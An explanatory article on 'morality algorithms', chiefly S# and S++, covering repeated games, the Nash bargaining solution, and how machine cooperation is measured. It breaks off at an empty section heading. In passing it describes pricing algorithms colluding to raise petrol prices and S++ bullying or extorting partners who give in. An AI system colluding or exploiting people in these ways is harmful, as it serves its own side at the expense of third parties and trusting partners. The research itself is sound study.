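# Morality algorithms: machines built to cooperate and compromise with people, and how they are tested

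## Repeated games and the algorithm called a morality algorithm

"Morality algorithm" is a name the press gave to S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a computer program that learns to cooperate with a partner over many rounds of games in which their interests partly agree and partly clash. The partner may be a person or another program. Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, developed S# with Iyad Rahwan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and six other researchers. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) presented the program in *Nature Communications* that January.

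The name "morality algorithm" comes from *Morality algorithm lets machines cooperate and compromise better than humans*, a report on the study by the technology news site New Atlas. The researchers claim less in their abstract, where they write that S# can cooperate with people and with other algorithms at levels that "rival human cooperation", which means matching people and not necessarily beating them. The stronger wording was already in use, since Snow (2017) had covered the preprint for the magazine *Science* ten months earlier, in a story that CSIRO reposted as *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans*. The two claims differ partly in who is playing. "Better than humans" makes most sense as a comparison between two machines playing each other and two people playing each other, while the claim in the abstract also covers a machine playing with a person.

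The word "morality" in the name probably comes from the university's press release, which New Atlas cites as its source. In BYU News' *Let's make a deal*, Crandall says the algorithm "is learning that moral characteristics are good", by which he means not lying and continuing to cooperate once cooperation has begun. Guo qualified the same idea in *AI Is Better at Compromise Than Humans, Finds New Study*, writing "Morality can be programmed. Kind of."

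Two years earlier, in June 2016, the psychologist Joshua Greene had used a similar phrase to mean something different. He called for a "moral algorithm" to decide whether a driverless car should endanger its passenger or the pedestrians when a crash is unavoidable. The philosopher Daniel Callahan, in The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars*, doubted that anyone could write one. S# doesn't rank lives or duties. Its designers measure its success by the payoffs it earns for its own side, and if it behaves well towards a partner, it does so because this earns higher payoffs in the games it plays.

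### The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and taking turns

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. At the other extreme, teammates share a single goal. Crandall and colleagues work with the games in between, the best known of which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Snow's version, two people face a criminal charge. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the partner serves three years. If both betray each other, each serves two years.

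Researchers usually replace the years in prison with points. Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (betrays the other player) without seeing the other's choice. In the version with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, the first number in each cell is player 1's points and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
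| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and player 2 can reason the same way, so two players who each look after themselves get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The AI company DeepMind (2017) calls this a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

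The same structure holds with more players. In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games in *When Agents Lie* (2026), five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Anyone who switches to the expensive meal gets 5 more in enjoyment but pays only a fifth of the extra cost, or 1.2, so everyone has a reason to switch. If all five do, each nets 2, but each would net 3 if they all ate the cheap meal.

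Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which two players who both swerve get 84 each. If only one swerves, that player gets 33 and the other gets 100. If neither swerves, both get 0. Neither choice is always best, because a player does better to keep going if the other swerves and to swerve if the other keeps going. Each player is therefore tempted to seem unwilling to swerve in order to collect the 100, but if both try this, they crash and get 0.

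In both of these games, the players can do well by repeating one pair of moves. In the Alternator Game, also from Oudah and colleagues, they both do well only if they switch between pairs. Each player has three moves, and none of the nine combinations pays both players more than 40. Two of the combinations pay 100 to one player and 40 to the other, and each favours a different player. If the players alternate between these two, each averages 70, but one of them has to accept 40 first and trust the other to accept it in the next round.

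In each round of these games, the players each make one choice at the same time. The abstract's claim concerns a wider class, repeated stochastic games, in which a round can be a sequence of moves. *Cooperating with Machines*, the study's preprint (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), gives the points for one of them, the Block Game. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A valid set of three scores the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid set loses points. The players can each build a set worth 18, but they average 25 each if one takes all the squares for 40 points while the other gets 10, and they swap roles in the next round. A player who dislikes this arrangement can spoil it halfway through a round by taking a block the other needs.

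### Why repetition makes cooperation pay

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and collect a payoff each round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, repetition changes the reasoning because a player can use the current move to reward or punish what the other did earlier. The simplest such strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both.

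Even a purely selfish player should cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose the payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5, and each round is followed by another with probability p. A player who defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. The partner defects in the next round, if there is one, and the player must cooperate in that round to return to mutual cooperation. The player then gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3p, so a single defection lowers the expected total when p is above two thirds. Defecting in every round also gains 2 at first, but the player then gets 1 instead of 3 in each later round, which lowers the expected total when p is above one half. The game does not have to be long for cooperation to be the better choice, since at p equal to two thirds it lasts three rounds on average.

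The repeated game has to be open-ended. If both players know that round 50 is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it. Both will then defect in round 50 whatever happens before, so cooperating in round 49 earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The forum essay *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* points out that the argument holds even when the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. Experimenters guard against this by not disclosing the game's length. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had people play between 50 and 57 rounds without telling them how many to expect.

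Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. So are two players who settle on an unequal division, if each would punish the other for departing from it. A repeated game often has infinitely many equilibria, and a player who meets a stranger does not know which one the stranger has in mind.

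Tit-for-tat is of limited help here. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, each keeps copying the other's last move, so their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0. Each then averages 2.5 per round instead of 3, and nothing in the rule ends the cycle. Generous versions of the strategy therefore leave some defections unpunished. A designer also has to know beforehand which move counts as cooperating. This is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Alternator Game cooperation is a pattern across two rounds, and copying the other player does not determine who takes the 100 first.

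### Learning algorithms and language-model agents

A learning algorithm is a program that changes how it acts based on the payoffs it has received. Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning algorithms for games, counts the partner's past moves, treats their frequencies as fixed, and picks the move with the highest expected payoff against them. Reinforcement learning tries actions, some at random, and comes to favour those that have produced high payoffs.

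Both methods tend to do badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the partner is learning too. Suppose the partner has cooperated in a fraction q of the rounds so far. If the partner continues at that rate, cooperating earns 3q per round on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is larger for every value of q. So a learner that treats its partner's behaviour as given will shift towards defection, the partner will do the same for the same reason, and both will end up with 1 point a round. The calculation leaves out the reason to cooperate in a repeated game, which is that today's move affects what the partner does later.

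Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran a more elaborate learner, which uses reinforcement learning and bases its choice on what both players did in the previous round. It could in principle discover that cooperation brings cooperation in return, but only if its partner already reciprocates, and a second learner at the start of a game is mostly trying things at random. In their simulations, this learner and fictitious play both settled on mutual defection within 100 rounds. Well after round 100, five other algorithms were still earning roughly what random moves would earn. They needed hundreds or thousands of rounds to settle, sometimes on cooperation and sometimes on defection.

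In all of these simulations, each algorithm played against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Self-play matters because a successful algorithm will spread and so meet its own copies more often. An algorithm that succeeds by exploiting weaker partners does badly against copies of itself. However, self-play does not show how an algorithm will do with people, because they do not behave as its copies do.

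Much of the recent work uses a different kind of player, the language-model agent. This is a program that chooses its moves and messages by prompting a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. The program sends the model the rules and the history of play as ordinary text, then reads a move out of the reply. *When Agents Lie* gives an example of such a prompt for a game called Weakest Link. The players on a project each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times their own. If everyone chooses 5, everyone earns $5, but if one player chooses 0, those who chose 5 each lose $10. The prompt sets out the rules and includes the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout."

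An agent of this kind adapts during a game mainly because its prompt contains the record of earlier rounds. Unlike S#, it does not need a payoff table in a fixed format to compute its strategies. Unlike a reinforcement learner, which starts from nothing, it also starts with whatever its training text contained about games. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is likely to be a great deal, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a scholarly search for the term in 2018 returned 49,600 results. Good play in that game is therefore weak evidence of good play in an unfamiliar one.

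### Three demands on a cooperating algorithm

Crandall and colleagues ask three things of an algorithm that is to cooperate with people and machines over the long run.

The first is generality, which means the algorithm must do well in a wide variety of games without its designers tuning it to any one of them. Even when two players have only two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties, there are 144 different game structures, and the researchers use all of them as their benchmark.

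They call the second flexibility, meaning that the algorithm must form a good relationship with a partner whose behaviour it knows nothing about in advance. It has to make exploitation unprofitable for a partner who is out to exploit it, and get cooperation from one who is distrustful and disinclined to cooperate. A program that always cooperates fails against an exploitative partner, who takes 5 points a round and leaves it with 0. One that always defects is safe from exploitation but will never win over a distrustful partner.

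The third demand is that the algorithm learn quickly enough to find effective behaviour within a few rounds of playing with people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say an experimenter can reasonably expect a person to sit through at most 100 repetitions, which rules out most of the learners in their simulations.

An algorithm can fairly easily meet one of these demands at the expense of another. Tit-for-tat is fast because its designer has already worked out what cooperation looks like in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that knowledge does not carry over to every other game. A reinforcement learner doesn't need such knowledge, but it takes more rounds to learn. The 2017 preprint lists a fourth requirement, the ability to communicate in a way people understand. The published version removes it from the list and includes signals with intuition, cultural norms and emotions as things that help people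 cooperate and that a machine might use to meet the other three requirements.

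## What counts as cooperation and compromise, and how each is measured

To test an algorithm against these demands, an experimenter must be able to recognise cooperation in any game, including games where no move is labelled "cooperate". Crandall and colleagues call the term "much more nebulous" outside well-known games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and note that players can cooperate to different degrees. For simplicity, they define mutual cooperation in each game as the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

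### The Nash bargaining solution

The definition starts from each player's maximin value, the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does. Anything above that is the player's gain from dealing with the other. Write u₁ and u₂ for the average payoffs per round under some joint plan, and v₁ and v₂ for the maximin values. Among the plans that leave neither player below the maximin value, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

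(u₁ − v₁) × (u₂ − v₂).

If either player gains nothing, the product is zero, so a plan scores well only if both players gain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, a player who defects gets at least 1, while a player who cooperates may get 0. Each player's maximin value is therefore 1.

| Joint plan | Average payoffs | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in every round | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4 |
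| Alternate between (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Alternate between (5, 0) and (3, 3) | 4, 1.5 | 3, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both defect in every round | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first three plans are compromises, meaning joint plans that split the gains from cooperation in some proportion. The third is very unequal, since player 1 takes six sevenths of the gains, but player 2 still does better than by defecting forever. Only the first plan counts as mutual cooperation. Playing (5, 0) in every round isn't a compromise, because player 2 could get more by refusing.

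Crandall and colleagues note in the preprint that the result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the payoff for betraying a cooperator rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player ranks the outcomes in the same way. But two players who take turns betraying each other now average 3.5 each, for a product of 6.25, compared with a product of 4 if both stay silent. The definition therefore counts taking turns as mutual cooperation in this game, although each betrayal would ordinarily be called defection.

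In the Block Game, players can settle for a safe 18 each or take turns getting 40 and 10, which averages 25 each. Taking turns gives the larger product as long as the maximin value is below 18 and the same for both players. If that value were 0, the product would be 625 for taking turns and 324 for the equal split. A third plan, in which the same player gets the 40 every time, would score 400. The formula would then rank taking turns highest, but it would also rank a permanently unequal deal above a wasteful equal one.

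Why multiply the gains, and not add them? *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the standard answer, which is that only the Nash solution has all of four properties:

- It is Pareto-optimal: no other plan would give one player more without giving the other less.
- It is symmetric, so players in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- It stays the same if someone rescales one player's payoffs or adds a constant to them.
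- It also stays the same if someone removes plans that the players were not going to choose anyway.

A second argument for the Nash solution does not rely on these properties. If two players take turns making offers, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. A more basic problem with adding the payoffs is that the plan with the highest total can leave one player worse off than with no deal.

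### The egalitarian alternative

The main alternative to the Nash solution here is the egalitarian solution, which *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) defines as the plan that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains. The two solutions coincide in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, because both players are in the same position in those games, but diverge when the players' positions differ.

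*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach is worth 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Gains are measured from zero. The egalitarian solution, which maximizes the worse-off player's gain, is to choose Stravinsky every time, giving that player 2. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains, is to choose each concert half the time. The players then average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. Choosing Bach every time gives the highest total.

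The argument for the Nash solution is that it doesn't require comparing one player's points with the other's. Suppose we record player 1's payoffs in units twice as large, so that 4 and 2 become 2 and 1. The players' preferences haven't changed, and the Nash solution is still to hear each concert half the time. But the egalitarian solution changes from Stravinsky every time to an even mixture. If points stand for how much each player cares about something, there may be no correct units to use.

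If the points are dollars, however, comparing them between players makes good sense, and the Nash solution doesn't take that comparison into account. It can also leave a player worse off when a new option is added. If Stravinsky were the only concert in town, both rules would give each player 2. When Bach becomes available, the Nash solution lowers player 2's average to 1.5, while the egalitarian rule keeps it at 2.

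The two rules can pick nearly the same outcome even in a lopsided game. Munoz de Cote and Littman tested their algorithm on games in which two players move around a grid towards goals and need each other to get out of the way. In the asymmetric game, a competing algorithm settled on payoffs of 32.1 for player 1 and 42.1 for player 2. Their algorithm found that both players would average about 37.2 if player 2 stood aside completely in about a tenth of the rounds, with payoffs of 85 and −10 in those rounds. Among mixtures of these two outcomes, the Nash product is also highest at about a tenth, because each point that player 2 gives up gains player 1 about one point.

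The choice of rule still matters, because programs that follow different rules can fail to agree. If one program aims for the highest total and the other for equal gains, the first goes to Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues found such failures when they paired learning algorithms in asymmetric games. Programs that could switch between rules cooperated significantly more, but the researchers note that the more readily a program accepts its partner's rule, the more easily a partner can exploit it.

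### Teamwork, altruism, obedience and collusion

This section concerns players whose interests partly conflict. Teammates have what Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. Two people who each want the only prize are rivals even though they want the same thing, and they become teammates only if they win or lose it together. Most situations mix shared and conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of the 144 two-player structures.

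Teams can fail too, if their members lack a shared convention. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which two language models had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. Its researchers had trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had anything to gain from failing, so they had nothing to bargain over.

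Altruism means giving something up for another's benefit without needing anything in return. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a set of tests for the dispositions of AI systems, scores cooperativeness as a drive to collaborate on mutual goals and distinguishes it from "unilateral charity". The Nash definition alone can't make this distinction, because a pair of altruists and a pair of self-interested reciprocators will both end up at (3, 3). If the partner starts defecting, the altruist may keep cooperating for 0 points a round, while the reciprocator stops.

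Obedience and cooperation differ in whose preferences count. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and an AI assistant "vertical" because the person's wishes take priority and the designer's task is to make the assistant share them. Cooperation in their sense is "horizontal", meaning that several parties each have preferences that deserve weight, and the researcher takes those preferences as given. For example, an assistant obeys when it books the flight its owner asked for, but it has to cooperate when it negotiates the price with an airline's program.

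Collusion is harder to separate from cooperation, because colluders do cooperate with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes it as generally secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. If two such algorithms had found the price that maximised the product of their owners' gains, they would have had a perfect score for mutual cooperation despite the higher prices for drivers, because the formula has no term for anyone outside the game. The original Prisoner's Dilemma also counts only the outcomes for the two suspects, who cooperate by keeping the truth from the police. A high score is therefore good news only if the game affects no one else, or if someone has checked how it affects them.

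### Lopsided deals and threats

A deal can be Pareto-optimal and still look uncooperative. Stastny and colleagues imagine a version of the concert game where one concert pays 15 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, and the other pays 1 and 11. Both deals are Pareto-optimal because player 1 does better in the first and player 2 does better in the second. But if player 2 insisted on the second, player 1 would lose 14 points so that player 2 could gain one. The Nash product reflects this difference, at 150 for the first deal and 11 for the second. It still allows unequal payoffs, as in the original concert game, where player 1 averages twice as much as player 2.

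Threats are a harder case. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can use an extortionate strategy, cooperating just often enough that the partner does best to keep cooperating, while the extortioner takes the larger share of the gains. The plan that averages 4 and 1.5 is one such deal. It falls short of the Nash solution, so in this case the definition gives the answer most people would want.

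People also resist such deals. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players earned more than the people they played against but less than the generous co-players did, because participants withheld some cooperation from them, even though this lowered their own scores. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had people play each other, and some tried extortion. It worked only in games where an extortionate strategy was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

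But a threat can also support a fair deal. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm enforces its egalitarian plan by threatening to attack any player who departs from it, and tit-for-tat relies on a milder threat. Dafoe and colleagues make a similar point about legal contracts, which let both sides agree to be punished if they break their word. The Nash definition is based only on payoffs, so it doesn't distinguish willing cooperation from cooperation out of fear.

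Power also affects the Nash solution through the maximin values. In a two-player game, the payoff a player can guarantee is also the lowest payoff the other player can force on them. Suppose two players can share 10 points. If both can guarantee only 0, the Nash solution is 5 each. If player 1 can guarantee 4 and player 2 only 0, it becomes 7 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. This is arguably realistic, since player 1 would not accept less than 4, but it is much less convincing as an account of fairness, particularly if player 1's advantage comes from being harder to hurt.

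### Payoffs, shared rounds and the partner's choices

Crandall and colleagues use two main measures. One is the payoff a player accumulates over the whole game, which they treat as the final test of success. The other is the share of rounds in which the pair plays the mutually cooperative solution. In their third user study the two had a correlation of 0.909, so differences in mutual cooperation accounted for about 83% of the variation in payoffs. The researchers nonetheless regard mutual cooperation as supporting evidence and not as a substitute for payoffs. (To rank algorithms against one another they also use six tournament metrics.)

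A player who always defects against a partner who always cooperates earns the highest payoff in the game without any mutual cooperation. An experimenter who reported only payoffs could therefore mistake exploitation for cooperation.

The share of rounds has a different weakness because it treats anything other than the chosen solution as failure. A pair who split the Block Game 18–18 in every round would score zero, the same as a pair who spend the game ruining each other's sets. This could bias a comparison between people and machines. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) found that pairs of people who could not communicate tended towards a safer and less efficient form of cooperation in a similar game, while pairs of robots often reached the efficient one. Looking at payoffs as well helps, since 18 points a round is better than a loss.

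Crandall and colleagues use two further measures to track cooperation over time. They count how many rounds a pair needs before it cooperates twice in a row, and then what percentage of those pairs never deviate afterwards. These measures can distinguish a pair that starts cooperating late and never stops from one that starts early but repeatedly lapses, even if both have the same overall share of cooperative rounds.

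A joint score also doesn't show which player is responsible for it. If a machine cooperates in 90% of rounds and its human partner in 60%, they cooperate together in between 50% and 60% of rounds, but the joint figure alone doesn't show that the person cooperated less. The experimenter also needs the partner's own cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the partner makes the cooperative choice, whatever the machine does. This rate is easy to compute in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a game where cooperation means taking turns, the experimenter must first define each player's part in the pattern.

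Language-model agents often play in scenarios without a payoff table, where none of these calculations can be applied directly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) instead uses scenarios designed so that an agent can reach its own goal only by finding a gain for others too. The designers sort the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand, and fill the other roles with recognisable types, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn player and the conditional cooperator. An agent's success at its own goal then measures its ability to cooperate, provided that no selfish strategy can also reach that goal.

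### Four meanings of "better than humans"

The press's claim that machines cooperate "better than humans" could mean any of four things, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Claim | What the experimenter compares |
|---|---|
| Machine pairs beat human pairs | Mutual cooperation between two machines and between two people |
| A machine draws more cooperation from people | How often people cooperate with a machine and with another person |
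| A machine itself cooperates more | How often a machine and a person cooperate when facing the same kind of partner |
| A machine helps people agree with each other | The agreements people reach with the machine's help and without it |

A program that always cooperates can score high on some measures of cooperation and low on others. Two copies of it cooperate in every round, so they outperform human pairs, and no person can cooperate more often than the program does. But a human partner soon discovers that it never punishes defection, so people may well cooperate with it less than they would with another person. Tit-for-tat cooperates less often, but it may get more cooperation in return because it retaliates.

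Helping people agree is a separate task because the machine need not be a player. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well in dealings with others, from that of a planner, who wants the whole group to do well. A mediating program fits the planner's perspective. It may have no payoff of its own, so the experimenter has to judge it by what the people get.

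The evidence that S# cooperates better than people comes from pairs of machines. Crandall and colleagues found that two copies of S# cooperated far more consistently than two people did. Even if a person and a machine cooperated more than two people do, the machine might be cooperating more consistently without getting the person to cooperate more.

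## How the S++ algorithm learns which compromise to seek

S# chooses its moves with an older learning algorithm, S++, which neither sends nor reads messages. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, designed S++ as an expert algorithm, a program that picks one of a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and follows it for a few rounds before picking again. No single expert has to do well against every partner, and S++ can compute most of them before the game starts, which saves rounds. S++ starts with a list of the deals that a game allows and only has to learn which of them its partner will accept, whereas a reinforcement learner has to come across cooperation by chance.

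### From a payoff table to five compromises

S++ takes a weight ω between 0 and 1 and looks for the joint plan that maximises

ω × (its own payoff) + (1 − ω) × (the partner's payoff).

At ω = 0.9, a point for S++ counts nine times as much as a point for the partner. Crandall and colleagues show the results for three weights in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5.

| Weight ω | Best joint plan | Payoffs (S++, partner) |
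|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | S++ cooperates, partner defects | 0, 5 |
| 0.5 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 0.9 | S++ defects, partner cooperates | 5, 0 |

The exact weights matter little here, since mutual cooperation comes out on top for any ω between 0.4 and 0.6.

A weighted sum can miss the deal that suits both players, such as taking turns in the Alternator Game. S++ therefore adds plans that alternate between two of the outcomes it has found. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives three more candidates, with average payoffs of (4, 1.5), (1.5, 4) and (2.5, 2.5). S++ leaves out cycles longer than two rounds because a partner would have trouble recognising them.

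The method also works when a round consists of several moves. S++ then plans the whole round as if one person were choosing both players' moves, again maximising the weighted sum. Crandall and colleagues applied this to a game in which two players with unequal payoffs share the energy on a small power grid. The candidate deals were spread out much as they are in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The version of S++ that played with people keeps five candidate plans. One is the plan closest to the egalitarian solution, which is (3, 3) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two more each give one player the highest payoff that still leaves the other with at least the maximin value, here (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). S++ chooses the remaining two so that the payoffs of the selected plans lie as far apart as possible.

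The fair plan in the set follows the egalitarian rule, but Crandall and colleagues measure cooperation by the Nash bargaining solution. Where the two rules differ, as in the choice between Bach and Stravinsky, S++ could settle on its fair plan and still score zero for mutual cooperation.

### Followers, punishments and the other experts

Each of the five plans becomes two experts. One plays its part of the plan whatever the partner does. The other, a trigger strategy, follows the plan until the partner departs from it, then punishes the partner by playing whatever keeps the partner's payoff lowest. It stops punishing once the partner's total payoff since the departure is less than the partner would have earned by following the plan.

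Suppose the plan is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once. S++ then defects too, and the partner's best response is to defect as well, which earns 1 point a round.

| | Partner's total | Total from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| After the defection | 5 | 3 |
| After one round of punishment | 6 | 6 |
| After two rounds of punishment | 7 | 9 |

After one round of punishment the partner has only broken even, so S++ punishes for a second round before cooperating again. A partner who cooperates during the first round of punishment gets 0 instead of 1. Their total is then 5 rather than 6, so the punishment ends a round earlier.

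Unlike tit-for-tat, a trigger strategy does not need a designer to label the moves. It compares points with a plan, so it works in any game where S++ can compute both. In the 2014 version, it also ignores a departure from the plan that clearly cost the partner points.

Unequal deals take longer to enforce. Suppose S++ insists on the plan that pays it an average of 4 points a round and its partner 1.5. Punishment holds the partner to 1 point a round, which is only half a point less than the deal pays. If the partner takes 5 in one round, it gains 3.5 points over the deal, so S++ must punish for eight rounds before the partner ends up worse off. S++ also loses points by punishing, since it earns only 1 a round in the meantime.

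Three further experts complete the set of thirteen:

- The maximin strategy guarantees S++ its maximin value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means always defecting.
- S++ takes a preventative strategy from the work of Crandall (2014), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, which extended the approach to games with several moves in a round.
- A reinforcement learner estimates how the partner responds to what both players did last, and computes the best reply.

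S++ has both followers and trigger strategies because some partners lead and others follow, and the algorithm isn't told which kind it has. A trigger strategy suits a partner who learns from experience, because that partner will discover that accepting the offer is the best option. It does badly against a partner who is making a fixed offer, which it is better to follow. The experts cover many familiar strategies, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma include always cooperating, a form of generous tit-for-tat and strategies that resemble extortion. The reinforcement learner soon learns to defect against anyone who always cooperates.

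### How S++ chooses among its experts

S++ divides the game into epochs of a few rounds and follows one expert in each. Its choice depends on two numbers. An expert's potential is the highest average payoff per round that S++ can expect from following it. For a trigger strategy, this is what S++ earns if the partner responds in the partner's own best interest, and for the maximin strategy it is the maximin value. The aspiration level is the average payoff per round that S++ currently treats as achievable. At the start of an epoch, S++ drops every expert whose potential falls short of the aspiration level:

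E(t) = {eⱼ in E : ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

Here t is the current round, E is the full set of experts, eⱼ is any one of them, ρⱼ(t) is its potential and α(t) is the aspiration level. E(t) is the reduced set S++ chooses from. If no expert qualifies, the 2014 version uses the reinforcement learner.

S++ then chooses from the reduced set by satisficing, which means accepting what is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, a report on the algorithm S from which S++ takes this step, traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon. S++ keeps the last expert if its average payoff over the epoch, R, was at least the aspiration level, α. If the payoff was lower, the 2014 version keeps the expert with probability (R/α)ᵐ, where m is the number of rounds in the epoch, and otherwise picks at random from the reduced set. With an aspiration level of 2.81, an expert that averaged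 1 over two rounds has about one chance in eight of being kept. An expert that falls just short of the aspiration level is usually kept, so S++ doesn't abandon a good arrangement because of a slightly low payoff.

After each epoch, S++ moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it has just received:

α(t + m) = λᵐ α(t) + (1 − λᵐ) R

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher λ makes the aspiration level change more slowly.

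For an illustration with made-up settings, let the aspiration level start at 3, let λ be 0.95, and let an epoch last two rounds. Suppose the partner defects throughout and S++ does too, so R is 1. Since 0.95² is 0.9025, the level after one epoch is

0.9025 × 3 + 0.0975 × 1 = 2.805, or about 2.81.

| Epochs completed | Aspiration level | Does a plan worth 2.5 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | No |
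| 1 | 2.81 | No |
| 2 | 2.63 | No |
| 3 | 2.47 | Yes |

After six rounds, S++ will consider a plan in which the two players take turns betraying each other, which gives each an average payoff of 2.5. If the pair then cooperates for one epoch, the aspiration level rises to 2.52 and S++ excludes the plan again. The 2014 version has experts for this plan, though a version limited to five plans may leave it out.

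Crandall set λ to 0.99 in 2014, and at that rate the same fall takes 30 rounds, more than half of a typical game with a person. A slow fall helps S++ win over a partner who needs time to accept a compromise, but it wastes rounds on one who never will. Crandall found that the same rule for dropping experts made another algorithm do worse over the first 100 rounds against Bully, a program that insists on the deal that is best for itself. The best response to Bully was an expert with low potential, which the algorithm couldn't use until its aspiration level had fallen.

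The 2014 version also has a safety rule. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, S++ plays only the maximin strategy if its total falls more than 100 below what the maximin value would have earned. This keeps its long-run average from falling below the maximin value, but it doesn't help in a short game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner could take advantage of a cooperating S++ for 500 rounds before the rule applied. In a 50-round game, S++ has to rely on its aspiration level and punishments for protection.

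### Bullying first, then a fair deal

S++ sets its first aspiration level to the highest potential of any expert, so it starts with the deals that favour it most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trigger strategy that offers the partner only 1.5 has a potential of 4, because a partner who would otherwise get 1 does best to accept. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, so it becomes an option only after the partner has refused the 1.5 offer for long enough to bring the aspiration level down.

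Crandall and colleagues show this pattern in Chicken, averaging over 50 runs for each kind of partner. Against a copy of itself, S++ first played the experts that bully, then switched to fair, cooperative ones when bullying failed. Against Bully, it learned to give way. Against a reinforcement learner that remembers the last two rounds, S++ quickly learned to bully and earned the higher payoff. The algorithm S, which does not drop experts below its aspiration level, failed to bully the same learner consistently. Bullying has to continue until the learner finds that resisting earns it less than giving way, and S kept changing its behaviour too soon.

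S++ is fair to its copies because they resist exploitation as well as it does, but a partner who gives in gets a worse deal.

Dropping experts also makes S++'s behavior easier for a partner to understand. Crandall notes that ordinary expert algorithms try one expert after another in the early rounds, which looks incoherent and gives a learning partner nothing to adapt to. Crandall added the rule for dropping experts to four existing expert algorithms and paired each with twelve partners in ten games. By round 1,000, on the payoff scale from 0 to 1, all four were within 0.05 of what they would have earned by always following the best expert. None of them had done this consistently without the rule.

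### The contest of 25 algorithms

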